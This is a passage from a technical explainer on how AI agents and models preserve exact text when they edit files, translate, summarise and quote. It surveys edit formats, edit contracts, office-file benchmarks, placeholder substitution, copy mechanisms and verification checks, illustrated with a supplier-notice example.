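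Another of those systems, Pi, has no similarity threshold. It ignores only differences in spaces and character forms, such as curly and straight quotation marks, and it keeps the original bytes of every line the edit doesn't touch. The edited line has less protection because Pi normalises with NFKC, which turns 10⁵ into 105.

When a targeted edit fails, the agent's fallback can lose the benefit of changing only part of the file. After three failed attempts, the agent system Hermes directs the model to its tool for writing whole files. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, instead uses a language model to repair the failed edit, which keeps the change local but adds another chance of a copying error.

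It isn't clear how much approximate matching helps. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) lists repeated text and differences in spacing or format as the typical causes of failed replacements on a standard coding benchmark. But in *Hashline vs Replace*, a programmer, nwyin, examined 20 failed edits by three models and found that spacing caused only one. In about 11, the model had invented the text to be replaced, and in about eight it had included line numbers that weren't part of the file. None of the 114 successful edits used approximate matching. If these results are typical, approximate matching adds risk for little gain, but 20 failures are too few to be sure.

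### Which format works best

In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to edit in several formats and measured how often its first answer passed the tests in five sets of Python tasks.

| Format | Average success |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Patch located by line numbers, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| The same with surrounding lines, and with numbers added to the source | 37.7% |
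| Patch located by the shortest unique text | 45.7% |
| Patch located by text, with at least three surrounding lines | 54.4% |
| Replacement of whole functions, located by text | 57.3% |

The model was poor at producing exact line numbers, even when the source displayed them. The program that applied patches by line number didn't check the old text, so nearly every patch applied, but many broke the code. Patches located by text failed to apply more often, because the model tended to choose text that occurred more than once. This kind of failure is better for a document with protected spans, since a rejected patch changes nothing.

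Cheng and colleagues attribute the success of whole functions to the model's training data, which was mostly complete pieces of code rather than scattered lines. If they are right, a complete clause might be easier for a model to write than half a sentence. But writing whole clauses would also make the model retype more protected text. The tests can't show which effect matters more, because they check whether the code works, not whether everything else stayed the same.

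Targeted edits aren't always shorter than whole-file rewrites. In search and replace, the model writes both the old and the new text, so changing a fraction f of a file with n tokens takes about 2fn tokens. Rewriting the whole file takes about n, which is fewer once more than half of the file changes. Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to choose the shorter format for each task. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of source code, the version that could choose between rewriting whole functions and the whole file averaged 482 output tokens, compared with 648 for whole-file rewrites. It solved slightly more tasks, 40.7% against 39.8%.

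The best format also depends on the model. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük, writing as _can1357 (2026), planted small bugs in files from a JavaScript project and tested 16 models on repairing them. Patches in OpenAI's style were the worst format for nearly every model, and about half of Grok 4's patches failed to apply. Models trained on that style may handle it better, and OpenCode gives it only to GPT models.

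Bölük's own format puts a short code, or hash, calculated from the line's content next to each line number. The model can then refer to a line as, say, `3:a7` instead of repeating the old text. The format matched or beat search and replace for most models. In nwyin's smaller test, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 95% to 70% on Python but raised it from 80% to 85% on TypeScript. Each score covers only 20 tasks, so the TypeScript gain is a single task.

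Even when a format makes it easy to leave text alone, the model may not do so. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) compared very small models of the same size, some of which edited by moving a cursor to insert and delete text, while others rewrote the text. The cursor models came closer to human revisions overall and needed a third of the steps, but the rewriting models were better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone.

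### When the file changes in the meantime

An agent reads Harrow's notice at 10:00. At 10:05, Begoña Ruiz corrects a digit in the account number. At 10:10, the agent updates the quantity by rewriting the whole file from the copy it read at 10:00, which restores the old account number. The notice looks normal, but Ruiz's correction is gone. This is called a lost update, and the outdated copy that caused it is called a stale read.

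Search and replace would have kept her correction, because the program changes only "(40 valves)" in the current file. An edit that targets a line number can go wrong even when nobody has changed that line. If she had added a date and a blank line at the top, the order line would have moved from line 3 to line 5. Replacing line 3 would then overwrite the company's name and leave two order lines, one for 60 valves and one for 40.

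Bölük's hashes are meant to catch this. If line 3 now has different content, its hash has probably changed too, in which case the program rejects the edit. A hash of two hexadecimal digits has 256 possible values, so a changed line would keep its old hash about once in 256 times.

Claude Code's rule is more flexible. It allows an edit to a file that has changed since the model last read it, as long as the text to be replaced still occurs there exactly and unambiguously. The result includes a notice that the file contains other changes, so the model can read it again before making an edit that depends on them. Claude Opus 4.6 and older models must always read a file before editing it, while newer ones can sometimes skip this.

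A rule that agents must read a file before editing it works only if software enforces it. OpenCode's description of its editing tool tells the model that an edit will fail if it hasn't read the file first, but *Harness Engineering* found nothing in the tool's source code that tracks reads.

### Edit contracts

*RevGuard* puts the limits of an edit into a contract that the agent can't loosen once it has prepared a change. The contract has six parts:

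C = (v, R, W, A, B, P).

The right-hand column shows what a contract for the change from 40 to 60 valves might contain.

| Part | Meaning | Contract for the notice |
|---|---|---|
| v | Base version | The version the agent read |
| R | Read set | `notice.txt` |
| W | Write set | `notice.txt` |
| A | Allowed files, which must include all of W | `notice.txt` |
| B | Largest number of changed lines | 2, one removed and one added |
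| P | Exact fragments that must survive | `Order number: PO-4471-B8`, the account number, the manager's sentence and the confirmation link |

The first fragment includes the words "Order number" because the confirmation link also contains PO-4471-B8. A check for the number alone would pass even if the order line were wrong.

The agent makes its change in a separate working copy. A preview then compares the result with the contract and calculates an identifier from the base version, the contract and the new text. To save the change to the real file, or commit it, the agent must present that identifier. If anything has changed since the preview, the commit fails and the agent must start from the current version.

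Few users would write such a contract themselves, so one language model drafts it from the request and another reviews it. An ordinary program then checks that the fragments exist and removes restrictions that conflict with the requested change. This doesn't always work, and in one case the drafting model protected a line containing the title the user wanted to replace. Contracts written by the people who designed the tasks could also be too strict, and agents succeeded slightly less often with them (44 of 48 attempts) than with the models' contracts (46 of 48).

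### The 900-run comparison

The largest test of *RevGuard* used 30 small editing tasks in LaTeX, a text format for scientific documents. Three inexpensive models attempted each task twice with each of five methods, for a total of 900 runs. During the runs, the benchmark introduced faults, such as deleting a section that had to stay, and recorded whether each fault reached the saved document. A later test repeated the tasks with Git, the standard version-control system for code.

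| Method | Successful runs | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file replacement | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Exact patch | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract drafted by a model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract drafted and reviewed by models | 151 of 180 | 0 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |

Whole-file replacement has 179 runs because the model provider never returned a usable result for one other run. Its clean record means little because it rarely completed a task.

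Git compares the original file with the agent's version and the colleague's version. It combines changes made in different places and reports a conflict if both changed the same lines. It found no conflict in 176 of the 180 runs. Git succeeded in all 36 runs in which the only difficulty was a newer version of the file or another person's change elsewhere in it. In the other 144 runs, it succeeded 17 times and let through all 123 faults. Git had no access to the user's request, so it merged the unrequested deletion of a section like any other change.

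The researchers planted the faults, so 132 isn't an estimate of how often models damage documents on their own. All were kinds of damage that a contract checks for, such as changes outside the permitted files and missing fragments. Stopping all of them shows that the mechanism works as designed on small LaTeX edits. Before the test, the researchers had set a stricter condition that every reviewed contract be usable. One wasn't, so they call the formal result inconclusive and treat the figures in the table as descriptive.

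An edit can also satisfy the contract and still be the wrong change. In a follow-up test, a model had to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?" but instead changed the same words in a comment, which readers never see. The preview accepted the edit because it altered two lines in a permitted file and damaged nothing on the list.

### Why office files are harder

A LaTeX file is plain text, but a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed package of many smaller files. Word may store a sentence in several pieces, split wherever the formatting changes, so searching the underlying file for the whole sentence can fail. Agents therefore often use a script that opens the package, makes the change and saves everything again. Anything the script's software doesn't support may be lost, even if the model didn't edit it.

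Much of what an agent must preserve in a file is not visible on the page. An Excel cell that shows a total may also contain the formula that calculates it. A workbook may have hidden sheets that supply values to the visible ones. A PowerPoint chart can store its numbers both in the chart and in a small embedded workbook, and the two copies should match. Text in a Word document is linked to its styles by their internal names.

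*The Last Mile Is the File* presents OfficeEditBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can handle such files. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for a month as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477, with two digits swapped. The agent has to correct the workbook, the chart in a presentation and the conclusions that depend on the figure, without changing the source records or the data for any other state or month. WorkBuddy, one of the three products in the benchmark, did all of this.

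The benchmark has 170 tasks, and the results date from September 2026. A task counts as passed only if every check succeeds.

| Tier | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one local edit | 43 of 50 (86%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Medium, linked content | 37 of 70 (53%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 44 of 70 (63%) |
| Hard, three linked files | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

These figures don't make a fair ranking, because the products ran under different conditions and some results include retries.

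Each hard task combines a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, and the spreadsheets have at least 160,000 rows. The three products returned readable files in 46, 50 and 49 of the 50 tasks, but none of those results contained every required update. A file that opens normally is therefore little evidence of a correct edit, and the zeros don't come only from strict rules about what should stay the same. Partial scores averaged between 44 and 51 out of 100.

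On the easy tier, Codex made all 50 requested changes correctly, but it failed eight tasks because a hidden sheet named "Lists" had become visible. The workbook would still be usable, but nobody had asked for this change, and it might show a customer something the author meant to hide.

Some of WorkBuddy's failures on the medium tier could do more harm. In one task the numbers were right, but the person who ran the test reported that the agent had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. The cell no longer updated with the source data, so a colleague would see a wrong figure after the next change. In another task, the agent changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as instructed, but left out the condition that the supplier must first submit a compliant invoice. In Harrow's terms, this is like extending "within 14 days" to "within 30 days" and losing the word "defective".

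### Strict checks without human validation

The benchmark's designers tested their checks on the easy tier with 50 reference answers, 50 unchanged files and 50 files that combined the right edit with an unrelated change. The checks accepted all the reference answers and rejected everything else. This shows that the checks enforce the designers' rules, but not that an office worker would agree with those rules. No independent reviewers have compared the checks' verdicts with human judgement.

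Some of the grading is doubtful. For example, an exact value was marked wrong because the reference value was rounded. The person running WorkBuddy attributed failures in five Word tasks to renumbered style names, which a reader might never notice. The recorded results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. The zero scores in the hard tier therefore show that no product met the full specification, but they don't show that all 150 attempts were worthless.

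### Changing too little

In another medium task, a company changed its rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late. WorkBuddy updated the rule but left a flight with a 15-minute delay marked as on time in two other places, which made the document inconsistent.

Of WorkBuddy's 33 rejected results on the medium tier, 25 failed at least one check on the required changes, 22 failed at least one on preservation, and 14 failed both. Only eight failed on preservation alone, so making fewer changes would have fixed few of these results and might have made others worse.

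Six of the systems in *Harness Engineering* tell the model not to go beyond the request. Mistral Vibe's instructions, for example, include "When fixing X, leave Y alone." That discourages over-editing, but it is bad advice when Y depends on X.

In *LEDGER*, Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to help models find such dependencies with a system that maps a document before editing it. The map records which parts refer to others, which need others to make sense, and which cover related topics. When a user changes a figure's caption, the system also retrieves the paragraphs that describe the figure, even if they don't mention its number. They tested it with six models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 generations. Given the whole document, the models kept it consistent 56.6% of the time on average. With the map and a check after each edit, that rose to 76.5%, although the models received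 less text. The full document contained every dependency, so missing information was not the only cause of the inconsistencies.

Harrow's notice has the order number in both the order line and the confirmation link. If Harrow assigns a new number, changing only the order line leaves a link that confirms the old order, but changing the number in the link as well could invalidate its `sig` code. The agent should change the order line and ask Harrow for a new link. A contract that allowed two changed lines but protected the old link would block the full correction, so the contract's limits have to allow for everything the request affects.

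## Inserting source text without having the model retype it

Targeted edits help little with a translation or a summary, where nearly every sentence is new. A program can still insert the parts that must stay the same, and the model only has to mark where they belong.

### Placeholders

One way to do this is to hide each protected span behind a placeholder, as localisation software does with web addresses. For a Spanish translation of Harrow's notice, the procedure has five steps:

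1. The program finds the protected spans, starting with the longest. The order matters because the confirmation link contains the order number. Replacing the order number first would put a marker inside the link.
2. It replaces each span with a marker that occurs nowhere else in the notice, and stores the original in a table.
3. The model translates the text, with an instruction to copy every marker exactly.
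4. The program counts the markers in the translation. Each must occur as often as it did in the source.
5. If the counts are right, the program swaps each marker for the stored original. If not, it asks the model to try again or reports the problem.

| Marker | Stored original |
|---|---|
| `[ORDER_1]` | `PO-4471-B8` |
| `[ACCOUNT_1]` | `GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32` |
| `[LINK_1]` | `portal.harrow.example/confirm?order=PO-4471-B8&next=%2Finvoices&exp=20261218&sig=a81f0c3e97d2` |
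| `[CODE_1]` | `discount = 0.05 if qty >= 40 else 0` |

The model receives "Please pay our invoice to `[ACCOUNT_1]`" and returns "Abonen nuestra factura en `[ACCOUNT_1]`". It never receives the account number, so it can't change any of the digits. It does have to copy the marker, but a mistake there is much easier to detect, because a misspelled marker such as `[ACCOUT_1]` isn't in the table, while an account number with a wrong digit still looks like an account number.

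How many times each marker should appear depends on the task. A summary may omit the discount code, so `[CODE_1]` can be missing, but a summary for the accounts department must include `[ACCOUNT_1]`. Counting markers also can't detect a swap. If the notice had separate accounts for payments and refunds, and the model exchanged their markers, each marker would still occur once.

### How often markers survive

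*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* reports the largest count, from translating training text for a program that finds personal data. TranslateGemma translated 69,480 texts into eight languages, with markers such as `[GIVEN_NAME_1]` in place of names and other labelled values. At first, 98.31% of the translations passed the checks. A general model, Gemma 4, retried the rest, which raised the total to 99.76% and left 164 texts rejected.

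The 98.31% includes markers that a program had repaired, so the share of translations that needed no repair was probably lower. TranslateGemma sometimes translated the name inside a marker, for example turning `[FAMILY_NAME_2]` into `[FAMILIA_NAME_2]`. The program ignored the name and used the number to identify the original. It helps to give every marker its own number, so that the number alone identifies it.

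More complicated markers did much worse. In a separate test on clinical text, each marker was followed by its value in a second pair of brackets, as in `[GIVEN_NAME_1][Kevin]`. A smaller version of TranslateGemma kept this format in 31 of 124 translations. Using the numbers in the markers to repair translated names recovered another 19, all Turkish. In the remaining failures, the brackets around the value were missing or detached from the marker.

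Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested placeholders in summaries and reply letters. His program replaces personal data with placeholders before a document goes to an outside model, then restores the data in the answer. Two small models, with 9 and 12 billion parameters, wrote 760 answers from British documents. They altered 65 placeholders, for instance by dropping a bracket, and the program restored all of them. The scoring recorded one failure, which a manual check traced to a scoring error.

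Beskorovainyi had set a pass mark of 99% of placeholders restored, which still allows errors in many answers. One model's English answers contained about 32 placeholders each, so at exactly 99%, with independent errors, only 72% of answers would be free of mistakes (0.99³²). The test also counted a value as restored if it appeared anywhere in the answer, so it would have missed values that had swapped places. All the documents were synthetic, and larger commercial models may treat placeholders differently.

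Models also left placeholders out or invented new ones. With the tags and prompt from another tool, pii-guard, the smaller model left out every tag in more than half of its answers. With Beskorovainyi's own program, the smaller model invented 106 placeholders across the English and Russian answers, while the larger model invented none. Most of the saved examples were `[ORG_2]`, in replies that referred to an organisation the document didn't name. No program can restore an invented placeholder, because it doesn't stand for any original text.

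Beskorovainyi's program accepts several altered forms of a marker. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter system, which restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the table and the stored details pass further checks. It leaves rewritten and invented placeholders as they are. Accepting altered markers recovers more text, but a strict system is less likely to insert the wrong text. For a bank account number, a leftover marker such as `[ACCOUT_1]` is safer than a wrong number because it can't be used to send money.

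### Lost context and grammar

A model can't use information that the program has hidden. If `[CODE_1]` replaces the discount rule, the model can't include in a summary that customers get 5% off for 40 valves or more. If a marker replaces the 40 in "40 valves", the model may use the wrong form of the noun in a Polish translation, because Polish uses different forms after 1, 2 and 5. It is therefore often better to leave quantities visible.

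Names are harder to reinsert in languages where their endings change with grammatical role. In Russian, Beskorovainyi's program restored only about 95% of name placeholders correctly, and about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. Most failures came from a component, borrowed from pii-guard, that changes a surname's form to fit the sentence. For example, it produced the plural "Kharitony" instead of "Kharitonov". Inserting the stored form unchanged would have avoided that error but made many sentences ungrammatical. Order numbers don't have this problem because they have no grammatical endings.

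Separate markers for the parts of a name can also cause errors. In the privacy-tagging project, Korean translations often kept the English order, with the given name first. A tagger trained on those translations labelled 65 of 79 Korean surnames as given names. One marker for the whole name would have kept its parts in a fixed order.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage* (2026) says that ordinary translation models usually handle placeholders badly because their training text contained none. It proposes using real names of the same type as stand-ins. A program could replace "Begoña Ruiz" with "Carmen Soto" in the signature of Harrow's notice before translation, then restore the original name afterwards. The stand-in preserves context such as the likely gender of the writer. But if the program fails to find the stand-in after translation, the notice goes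 out signed by Carmen Soto and looks normal, whereas an ordinary marker would have exposed the mistake.

### Spans the detector misses

Placeholders protect only the values the program finds. Beskorovainyi tested existing tools for detecting personal data on 1,000 synthetic documents per language. The best tools left at least one whole value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the British ones. The British documents had about 26 relevant values each, so a tool could find most values and still miss one in most documents. When the documents had no added typing errors or unusual number formats, the figures fell to 41% and 38%.

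His own program left a whole value visible in 0.3% and 0.2% of documents, but he had developed it on earlier documents from the same generator, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on real correspondence.

When a detector misses a value, the model receives it as ordinary text. That is a leak if the aim is privacy, but if the aim is fidelity, the model may still copy the value correctly. The missed values can be the risky ones, however. For example, a detector that accepts only account numbers with valid check digits would skip a mistyped number, which the model might then "correct" without flagging the change. Harrow's order number follows no public standard, so the program needs a rule for it or a user has to mark it by hand.

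False alarms also cause errors. If the detector mistakes "Friday" for a company name, the word will stay in English in the Spanish translation, and counting the markers won't catch the mistake because the count will be correct.

### Quoting by reference

For quotations, the model can choose a passage and leave the wording to a program. The program numbers the sentences of the source, the model answers with a number, and the program inserts that sentence. In Harrow's notice, "Disregard our earlier instructions and use the new account" is the fifth item if the heading is the first. A model writing a summary for the accounts department could produce:

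`Harrow has new bank details. Its notice states: {QUOTE 5}`

The inserted words match the source exactly, including any misspellings. A sentence number outside the range is easy to detect, but a wrong number within it inserts a real sentence from the source that may be irrelevant, just as an out-of-date line number can put an edit in the wrong place.

Anthropic introduced a citation feature of this kind for developers in January 2025. It splits a supplied document into sentences and takes the quoted text for each citation from the document. The model still writes the answer around the citations, so a quotation it types there may not match the source.

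Research on citations has paid little attention to exact wording. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found only one paper that placed verbatim excerpts in the generated answer. Most of the work concerned references that let readers check a claim. The survey also cites evidence that people trust answers significantly more when they include citations. That trust makes a badly chosen passage more dangerous, because readers may take exact words as a sign that the whole answer is sound.

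#### A test on medical guidelines

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared quoting by line number with asking the model to copy sentences. The test used 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital, such as which blood tests a patient with a kidney injury needs on admission. A program scored each answer against a reference answer on recall (the share of the reference's words that appeared in the answer) and precision (the share of the answer's words that appeared in the reference).

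| Method, with gpt-oss-120b | Recall | Precision | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying sentences | 83% | 79% | 45 words |
| Choosing line numbers | 94% | 54% | 109 words |

Choosing line numbers missed less but included much more. Its higher recall may come partly from the reference answers, which the researchers also built by selecting lines. On a second set of guidelines, where clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, recall was 57% for line numbers and 53% for copying, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. None of these scores measures how often the copying method changed a word.

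Three clinicians also reviewed the line-number answers to the 96 questions. They found no major omissions and judged 62.5% of the answers to be about right in scope, but 29% contained unnecessary material and four answers were irrelevant to the question. The excess was greater with long national guidelines. GPT-5 mini selected an average of 441 words per question, while the reference answers averaged 28.

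All of this text matched the program's copy of the source, but that copy could differ from the original. Ive and colleagues had converted the guidelines from PDF and cleaned them by hand, and any error at that stage would appear in every quotation of the affected text. Even an exact passage can mislead if the next sentence contains an exception that the model didn't select.

#### Letting the model write the words first

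In a related method, the model writes the passage, then a program finds the matching text in the source and uses that instead. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) applied this method to criminal judgments. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts the court had established, but it occasionally changed the text, especially special characters and uncommon legal terms. A program then aligned the output with the original, which effectively removed the invented wording.

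The privacy-tagging project used a stricter version. The model copied each name or number and labelled every occurrence, and a program rejected the answer if the number of occurrences didn't match the source. With both approaches, the model doesn't have to count characters or lines. The risk depends on how loose the matching is, as it does when an editing tool accepts approximate matches.

### Copy mechanisms inside the model

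Researchers have also built copying into the models themselves. Early neural models for translation and summarisation had a fixed vocabulary of whole words, so they couldn't write a name or number outside it. Jiatao Gu and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with CopyNet, which uses a single probability distribution that covers both generating a word from the vocabulary and copying one from the source.

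The pointer-generator network, which Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning introduced in 2017, makes the choice explicit. At each step it calculates a number g between 0 and 1, and the probability of the next word w is

P(w) = g × P_vocabulary(w) + (1 − g) × A(w),

where A(w) is the total attention on the places where w occurs in the source. Suppose PO-4471-B8 isn't in the vocabulary, so its probability there is 0. If g is 0.2 and 90% of the attention is on the order number, its total probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

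Such a model can write words it has never seen, but it still chooses each one by probability. Zhang and colleagues point out that these designs were meant to improve the output in general, not to reproduce every character. Modern tokenizers can build almost any string from smaller pieces, which removed much of the original need for such designs.

### How CopyGen works

Zhang and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026 with CopyGen, which adds three small networks to an existing language model without changing the model itself. The networks determine when to start copying, how far to copy, and how much of the result to keep.

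CopyGen decides when to start copying by finding the longest stretch at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. It considers copying only if this match is at least five tokens long. A small network then uses the match length and the model's internal state to choose between copying and ordinary generation. Suppose the model has written "The Supplier shall replace defective", with one token per word. The match has five tokens, and the source continues with "valves". If the source also had a clause about defective hoses, there would be two possible continuations. CopyGen relies on matching the surrounding text, as induction heads do. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on highly repetitive documents.

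The five-token requirement also limits how much CopyGen can help with short strings. If a summary mentions PO-4471-B8 in a new sentence, the model may have already generated most of the number before the match is long enough.

A second network proposes how many tokens to copy. On scientific articles with Qwen3 8B, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted passage was 140. A proposal that is too long does little harm, because the next step can shorten it.

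**How much to keep.** The model reads the proposed passage and gives every possible token a score at each position. The source margin compares the score of the source's token, x, with that of its best competitor:

Δ = score(x) − max score(v), over all tokens v other than x.

If Δ is positive, the model would have chosen the source's token anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that correctly copied tokens usually have large positive margins, while errors cluster near zero. The right token often scores just below its competitor when the model miscopies a character. If the model copies past the end of the passage, the next source token often scores just above the token that should have ended the copy.

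The third network therefore adds a correction b, which can be anything between −8 and 8:

adjusted margin = Δ + b.

CopyGen keeps the passage up to the first token whose adjusted margin isn't positive. In the random key where the model replaced a capital P with a lowercase one, the source had "IPv", but the model gave "Ipv" a slightly higher score. Suppose the scores were 17.9 for "IPv" and 18.2 for "Ipv". The margin is 17.9 − 18.2 = −0.3, so an ordinary model writes "Ipv". A correction of 1.1 raises the margin to 0.8, so CopyGen keeps the capital letter. Near the end of a passage, a negative correction can stop the copying by lowering the margin to zero or below.

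The correction has to be learned, because a low margin can mean either that the model has nearly made a mistake or that the passage is over. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3 8B's exact match on contracts, articles and code from 58.0% to only 59.5%, while the trained network reached 72.9%. Its training concentrates on close decisions, with each token weighted by

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(yΔ)),

where y is 1 inside the passage and −1 beyond its end. A token inside the passage with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, and one with a margin of 10 has a weight of about 0.00005.

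### What CopyGen improves

Zhang and colleagues tested CopyGen on their copying benchmark. The table gives the average exact match for three models with four to eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training the model itself further on similar examples.

| Material | Original models | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
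| Articles | 62.3% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 95.2% |

CopyGen helped most with random keys and articles. On contracts, where copying was only part of the task, fine-tuning worked far better than CopyGen. Once the models were fine-tuned, CopyGen's remaining gain came almost entirely from random keys.

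The add-on also needs suitable training examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained it for Qwen3 8B on articles and code, then tested it on contracts, exact match was 16.3%, the same as without it. It transferred much better to articles and code.

They also tested three commercial or larger models without CopyGen. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 56% on contracts and 99.2% on random keys. It averaged 82.5% overall, higher than any small model with CopyGen alone. The other two, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small, inexpensive models. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would do, or how much CopyGen would improve their results.

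### Why faster copying isn't more accurate

Several older methods, such as LLMA and CopySpec, also propose long passages from the source, but only to save time. Checking a proposed passage takes a model much less time than generating it token by token. Both methods keep a proposed token only if the model would have chosen it anyway.

This rule preserves the model's mistakes. In the key, the program correctly proposes "IPv", but the model predicts "Ipv", so the check replaces the correct token with the wrong one. In the benchmark, LLMA was nearly five times as fast as ordinary generation and CopySpec about three times, but neither changed the original models' accuracy. CopyGen was about 15 times as fast because it accepted long passages in one step. With software already optimised for speed, the advantage fell to between five and six times.

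Forcing a model to follow the source doesn't solve the problem either. One method allowed only tokens that could continue a passage in the source. It scored 0% on contracts because the clauses had to go into JSON, which the rule didn't allow. Another method, which always copied the longest matching continuation, scored 93% on code, better than CopyGen, but 0% on contracts and random keys. Neither rule determines where the requested passage starts and stops.

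### Choosing a method

| | Placeholders | Quoting by reference | CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The stored text is exact if its marker survives | The words of the chosen passage are exact | None, but fewer copying errors |
| Remaining risks | Missed spans, swapped markers, poor grammar | A wrong, excessive or misleading passage | Wrong boundaries and occasional wrong tokens |
| Cost | A detector, a table and some retries | Numbering the source, and often longer quotations | Training examples for each kind of material, though output is faster |
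| Access to the model | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests | Token scores and internal states |

As the last row shows, users of commercial chatbots can't use CopyGen unless the provider builds it in. CopyGen suits organisations that run their own models and often extract long passages.

For Harrow's notice, placeholders are the natural choice for the account number, order number, link and code, because a program can find these items and their grammar rarely matters. Quoting by reference suits the manager's sentence in an English summary.

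## Checking that protected text survived

Even with placeholders and inserted quotations, the model usually writes some protected text itself. The program that sent the document normally still has the source, so it can compare the model's output with the source before anyone uses it. The table lists the main checks from strictest to loosest.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
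| Hash of an untouched region | Every byte in the region is the same | Changes outside the region |
| Diff against a list of allowed changes | Nothing else changed | A listed change that was a mistake |
| Exact search for each quotation | The words occur in the source | A wrong speaker or missing context |
| Inventory of links and identifiers | The same items occur equally often and in the same order | Changes to ordinary words |
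| Check digits | The number is well formed | A different valid number |
| Structured comparison | The fields have the same values | Anything the parser ignores |
| Judgement by another model | The model noticed no important difference | Small changes with large effects |

The list excludes round-trip tests, which are better for evaluating a model than for checking one document because the return edit can add its own errors.

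### Hashes and diffs

A hash, a short code that can reveal a changed line, can also cover a whole passage. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code, and in practice two different texts never produce the same one. If a model should change only the order line of Harrow's notice, a program can separately hash the text before and after that line in both the original and the model's version. If both pairs of hashes match, the account number, link and discount rule are byte-identical.

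When two hashes don't match, they don't show what changed, and the cause may be trivial. Some Windows programs end each line with two bytes where other programs use one, so saving the notice in a different editor can change every hash without changing a visible character.

A diff lists the differences between two versions, which can be checked against a list of allowed changes. For the correction from 40 valves to 60, that list should contain the complete new line, `Order number: PO-4471-B8 (60 valves)`. An entry that only permitted a change to the order line would also allow PO-4417-B8, which has two digits swapped. *RevGuard*'s preview is a looser version of this check because it doesn't specify the new text. Diffs are of little use for a translation, where nearly every line differs.

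The list of protected strings can itself be wrong. In the 900-run *RevGuard* comparison, the one failed setup happened because the reviewing model twice supplied a fragment with too many backslashes, so it didn't occur in the original file. The repaired version discards any fragment the reviewer adds that doesn't occur exactly in the original file.

### Searching for quotations

To check a summary, a program can collect every passage in quotation marks and search the source for it. A plain search rejects some legitimate quotations, such as those with an ellipsis, so several projects sort matches into levels.

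*GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about Canadian law, has six levels for quotations from statutes:

1. The quotation is byte-identical to part of the statute.
2. It is identical once the program ignores extra spaces and marks for bold or italic text.
3. It is identical once the program also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation.
4. It combines separate fragments, each of which is in the statute.
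5. At least half of its fragments are in the statute.
6. It meets none of these conditions.

The fourth level exists because the model often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant sub-paragraph and left out the text between them. This can be legitimate, but it can also reverse the meaning. If a contract states that "The Supplier shall not be required to replace valves damaged by frost", the quotation "The Supplier shall … replace valves damaged by frost" consists of two exact fragments but means the opposite. A person should therefore look at any quotation that omits text.

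In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models pass this kind of check. They gave 14 models relevant sections of American clinical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and asked for a short verbatim quotation after every clinical claim. The looser score in the table also accepts quotations that differ in capitals, minor symbols or formatting, or that have an ellipsis in the middle.

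| Model | Exact | Exact or loosely matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% |

The best models can therefore copy short passages almost perfectly when they are given the source and explicitly asked to copy it. For weaker models, the failure rate depends heavily on the matching rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 fails more than half the time under one rule and less than a third under the other.

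### An inventory of the supplier notice

Links and identifiers have recognisable forms, so a program can list them in both versions and compare the lists. Wisniewski and colleagues did this with one string per sentence. A whole document also needs a count of each item and a record of the order. The following pseudocode does this for Harrow's notice:

```
LINK    = "portal.harrow.example/" and all that follows, up to a space or backtick
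ACCOUNT = "GB", 2 digits, 4 letters, 14 digits, with or without spaces
ORDER   = "PO-", 4 digits, "-", 1 letter, 1 digit
(no letter or digit may directly precede or follow an ACCOUNT or ORDER)

inventory(text):
    items = empty list
    go through text from left to right:
        if a LINK, ACCOUNT or ORDER starts here:
            add its exact characters to items
            jump to the end of the match
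    return items

check(source, output):
    A = inventory(source)
    B = inventory(output)
    for each different item x in A or B:
        if count of x in A ≠ count of x in B:
            report x and both counts
    if all counts agree but A ≠ B:
        report "order changed"
```

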